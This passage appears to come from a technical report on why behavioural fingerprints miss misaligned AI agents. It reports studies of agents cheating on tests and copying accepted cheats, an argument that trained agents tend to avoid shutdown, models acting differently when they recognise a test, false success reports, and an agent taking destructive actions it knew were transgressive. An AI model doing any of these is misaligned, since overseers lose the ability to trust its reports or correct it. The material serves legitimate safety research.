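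On the training levels, an agent heading for the coin and an agent heading for the end of the level can take exactly the same route. If they do, collecting more training episodes would not help distinguish them.

The same study includes a maze with keys and chests. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a sensible strategy. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, but the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. Collecting keys would not have looked suspicious to someone watching the training episodes.

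*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) defines the training-compatible goal set as all reward functions under which the trained agent's actions were optimal in the states it visited during training. For CoinRun, the set includes both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level". Rewards in unvisited states do not affect the reward the agent received in training, so swapping them always gives another goal in the set.

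Krakovna and Kramar use this to argue that a trained agent is likely to avoid being shut down. Suppose an agent in an unfamiliar state can either shut down or carry on, and carrying on lets it reach any of n states that it can revisit forever. It receives the reward for shutting down only once. If future rewards count for enough, shutting down can be the best choice only if its reward is higher than that of each of the n states. Swapping the shutdown reward with the reward of any one of those states makes carrying on the best choice, and each of the n swaps gives a different goal that is still compatible with training. So for every goal that favours shutting down, at least n favour carrying on. With nine such states, at least 90% of the goals that favour one option over the other favour carrying on.

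The 90% figure is a probability only if training picks a goal at random from the set, as Krakovna and Kramar assume. The CoinRun agents learned the same wrong goal with different random seeds, which suggests that training strongly favours some goals over others. The theorem also assumes that the agent can't return from the unfamiliar state to any state it visited in training. The figure is therefore a poor forecast, but it shows how little we can learn from the training record about what the agent would do when faced with shutdown.

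*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves limits on what even unlimited data about an agent's behaviour can reveal about its reward function. If the agent behaves optimally, its trajectories barely constrain the reward in states it never visits. The main restriction is that going to those states must not earn more total reward than what the agent did.

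Some of this uncertainty is harmless, because two goals that always call for the same behaviour in one environment can't cause different behaviour there. But they may call for different behaviour if the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability. One goal gives a reward of 1 for reaching either state, and another gives 10 for X and −8 for Y. The action's average reward is 1 under both goals, so behaviour in this environment can't distinguish them. If the action later leads only to Y, it is still worth 1 under the first goal but −8 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for rewards that depend on the next state.

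### Testing where the goals come apart

The obvious remedy is to move the coin. Skalse and colleagues point out that data from several environments can rule out goals that data from one environment cannot. Langosco and colleagues also used new environments to find out what their agents had learned. Both "move right" and "go to the wall at the end" explained the CoinRun results, so they made the wall permeable. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it, which supports "move right".

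Varied levels help during training too. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents were much more likely to go for the coin in the test. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies how many such levels an agent needs, and calls a level "distinguishing" if pursuing the wrong goal there can earn less of the true reward.

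Ordinary training maximises the average return, which rare levels barely affect. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and 1% of levels are distinguishing, failing all of them lowers an agent's average return by at most 0.01. Training that gets within 0.01 of the best possible average may therefore produce an agent with the wrong goal.

A fingerprint pooled across all levels can hide misalignment that appears in only a few of them. If two policies behave identically in 99% of levels and every episode has the same length, the total variation distance between their overall state distributions is at most 0.01. A developer should therefore make a separate fingerprint for the levels that distinguish the policies.

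Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested an alternative that minimises worst-case regret. Regret is the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent gets. A program called an adversary chooses the training levels, looking for ones where the agent's regret is high. If the agent ignores the true goal, the adversary should choose more and more levels where doing so leads to high regret. In theory, an agent that comes close to minimising its worst-case regret must do well on any mix of the available levels.

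In the experiments, a simulated mouse moved through mazes. The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. The agents were then tested on distinguishing levels.

| Task | True goal | Wrong goal | Share that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
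| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

On the corner task, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some worked with fewer. The best version worked at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels in all three tasks. It could edit levels to make similar ones and was given the highest possible return in each level. When the same method had to estimate that return from the agent's past results, it did worse than ordinary training on the keys and chests task. High returns are hard to reach by chance in levels with few chests, so the method probably underestimated how much better the agent could have done.

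These methods also need a correct reward in the distinguishing levels and a way to find those levels. When the original mix contained none, the editing method succeeded only if its edits could create them. A developer could use a similar search to choose test levels for fingerprinting, although the study used it only for training.

### Behaviour too rare to appear in a sample

If a behaviour occurs in a share p of episodes, the probability of seeing it at least once in n independent episodes is

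1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a behaviour occurs in 1 of 1,000 episodes, a sample of 100 episodes has a 9.5% chance of containing an example. Raising the chance to 95% takes about 3,000 episodes. If a developer sees no examples in n episodes, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

Finding no cheating in a sample is weak evidence about situations outside it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether AI agents cheat on programming problems. In one experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 didn't cheat in any of 84 cases, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.5%. In another, none of 3,055 agents using a different model cheated on one of the problems, which would put the rate for that problem below about 0.1% if the agents were independent. But on another problem in the same experiment, the share of agents that cheated reached 30%.

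Even when a sample contains a misaligned episode, the fingerprint may not show it. One such episode among 3,000 of equal length changes the total variation by at most 1/3,000, far below any realistic noise floor. The developer therefore has to check episodes one by one, and if the check detects only half of the misaligned ones, the number of episodes needed for a 95% chance of catching one rises to about 6,000. When misaligned episodes are this rare, most of those the check flags may also be false alarms.

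A better approach is to look for situations that make the behaviour more common. If it occurs in 1 of 20 episodes in one such situation, running 59 episodes there gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. This kind of stress test shows that the agent can behave this way, but the developer needs logs from ordinary use to measure how often it does. If an agent handles 100,000 tasks a day, a behaviour that occurs in 1 of 1,000 tasks would appear in the logs about 100 times a day, though the harm may already have been done by then.

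### Behaviour that depends on context

Vaid's experiments also show how much an agent's behaviour can depend on what other agents have done. In each problem, one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions told agents not to work around the tests and to report a task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

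Agents using gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, which labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The model's weights and the rule against cheating were the same throughout.

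A further experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record for three models.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The 44% cheating rate for gpt-5.6-luna is much higher than the 7% for agents working alone, probably because of one sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated.

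Vaid suggests two explanations for the copying. The "accepted" label may act as permission, or the record may show agents a method that works. There is some evidence for both. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, so the label matters. But most agents still copied the cheat, so the label can't be the whole explanation.

A fingerprint of an agent working alone would miss this. If the state includes the shared record, the lone agent never visits a state where the record contains an accepted cheat, like the third door in the fork example. If the state omits the record, the same policy seems to change for no reason.

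An agent's conversation history also affects whether it cheats. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. The two rates were much closer, at 39% and 32%, for new agents that inherited an earlier agent's notes but not its conversation.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem. But a similar episode occurred without a planted cheat in a Google DeepMind study, described in the newsletter Import AI's *DeepMind's cheating math agents* (2026). A group of 100 agents had correctly solved 37 of 71 mathematical problems when one agent found a flaw in the grading program. Over the next 27 minutes, the group "solved" the other 34 as the exploit spread. According to Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told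 on them*, 14% of the agents cheated despite instructions not to, and about a quarter reported the cheating. Because the agent found the flaw almost an hour into the run, a fingerprint from the first 50 minutes would have given no warning.

### When a model recognises a test

Being tested can change how a model behaves. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 language models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than older models from the same company. But Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so the results don't show how often models notice a test unprompted or act differently because of it.

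Separate evidence suggests that models sometimes act differently when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran two models in an environment that tempts them to take a shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned that the environment was part of a benchmark for agent behaviour. The rate for Fable 5.1 hardly changed, falling from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one environment and took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results tentative.

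Models can behave better when told that a situation is real, as well as when told that they are being tested. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 35 open models harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, compared with 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response and 12.2% when told that the situation was real.

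*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for signs that a model treated an audit as a test and let this affect a choice. The company found such signs in 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the figure doesn't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of one model because the model so often mentioned being tested.

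A developer can check for this kind of dependence by running the same tasks with and without a cue and comparing the two batches with a permutation test. If the fingerprint records whether the agent took the shortcut, about 45 runs in each batch would be enough to detect a drop in the shortcut rate from 34% to 7% with 90% power. This check works only for cues the developer thinks of. If both versions contain some other sign of a test, the agent may behave the same way in both and differently in real use. Logs from ordinary work avoid that problem, but they contain fewer of the situations a developer most wants to see.

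### Features that the record leaves out

Merging two states can hide a difference between policies but can never create one. In the fork example, if we record only "in a room" instead of which room, the total variation between P and Q falls from 0.72 to zero.

For a language-model agent, the missing feature might be whether a message is true. Suppose two agents edit a file, run the tests and report that everything works, and the tests fail for only one of them. That agent's report is false, but a record of tool calls would be the same for both.

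This kind of false report is easy to miss. When peralice skimmed the runs that a grader had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2's explanations made the grader look wrong. A closer reading showed that the model had misstated some numbers in its own code and the difference mattered.

The way a researcher measures a feature can also hide it. Nayan and colleagues scored the same responses to harmful requests in two ways. Changing the introduction had a significant effect in 1 of 140 comparisons when they searched for keywords, and in 21 when a language model read the responses.

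Developers can add a feature that compares the agent's claims with the log, such as whether it reported success after a failed test. This works only for claims about things the log records. Splitting every state into a "true" and a "false" version also doubles the number of bins, which raises the noise floor of an evenly filled histogram by about 41%. A feature in the log can still be missing from the fingerprint, as visit rates are in a supervector that keeps only the means.

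The reason for an action is harder to record. An agent may open a test file to learn the required format or to find the expected answers, and the visit looks the same in both cases. A developer can sometimes find out the reason by changing the situation, as Langosco and colleagues did with the permeable wall. For example, if removing the answers from the test file makes the success rate collapse, the agent was probably relying on them.

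### Reference sets with the same fault

Anomaly detection relies on the reference policies being good, but policies trained in the same way can share a fault. If a developer used ten of the CoinRun agents as the reference set, a new agent that ignored the coin would look normal, even on levels with the coin in a random place, where an agent that correctly went for the coin would look anomalous.

Enlarging the set doesn't help if the new members have the same fault. With a threshold set using 99 faulty policies, the detector would have the promised false-alarm rate of 1%, but that means it would flag only 1% of other policies with the same fault.

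Selecting policies by their results can make a reference set worse. In Vaid's experiments, the automatic check accepted only code that passed the faulty test, which no correct solution could pass, so a reference set made from accepted submissions would contain no correct solutions. Slow drift can also contaminate a reference set if the developer keeps adding recent checkpoints without examining them.

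Changing the set of reference policies can change the result even when none of them is faulty. Li and colleagues had six models produce transcripts of ordinary use and had each model judge how test-like all the transcripts seemed. Differences between the models that produced the transcripts explained 11.25% of the variation in these judgements. All the judges found Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the least test-like. A mixed pool of transcripts can therefore change which model seems best at recognising tests, so Li and colleagues recommend using transcripts from the same model family as the model under study.

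In anomaly detection, a policy's closest relatives make the fairest comparison, but they are also the most likely to share its faults. One solution is to use two reference sets. Sibling runs can show how much behaviour normally varies. A few policies trained on more varied levels can show what good behaviour looks like, once they have been checked in situations where the goals call for different behaviour.

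### What transcripts and internal activations can add

To fill some of these gaps, a person or a language model can read the transcript of a run, or researchers can examine the activations, the numbers the network computes internally. Researchers often use a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise a particular concept in the activations.

| Problem | Reading transcripts | Examining activations |
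|---|---|---|
| Two goals produce the same visits | Helps if the agent mentions its goal | Helps if researchers can find the goal inside the network |
| The behaviour is rare | Can recognise a single case, once one occurs | Might reveal a warning sign before a case occurs |
| The model recognises a test | Helps if the model says so | Can work even if the model doesn't |
| A message is false | Can compare the message with the code or log | Needs a reliable probe for dishonesty |
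| The reference set has the same fault | Needs no reference set, but the reviewer may share the fault | The examples used to train the probe may share the fault |

In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer read the code that agents submitted and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. A fingerprint based on tool calls might well have missed these cheats, since honest and cheating agents both read files, write code and submit it. The reviewer used gpt-5.6-luna, the same model as the agents, so a model that often cheats can still recognise cheating. But catching a cheat did not stop it from spreading. Of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always labelled "rejected", 59 cheated as well.

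The clearest result on activations comes from Nayan and colleagues, who rewrote prompts so that models did worse than chance at saying whether the prompts came from a test. Probes could still separate test prompts from the others with an AUC above 0.98, so the information was present in the network even when the model's answers did not reveal it.

However, a strong internal signal doesn't necessarily affect what a model does. Nayan and colleagues compared several measures of test awareness across models, and only 1 of 15 correlations was significant. They also warn that a probe may detect the format of test prompts instead of the fact that they are tests.

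Activations may also contain information about an agent's reasons. In a 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. A list of visited states could show the destructive actions but not that awareness.

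Different parts of a network can suggest different goals. The CoinRun agents had one component that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. The second component's estimates were highest when the agent was next to the wall at the end of the level, so a researcher who examined only that component would have expected the agent to stop there. But the wall was permeable, and the agent ran straight through it every time.
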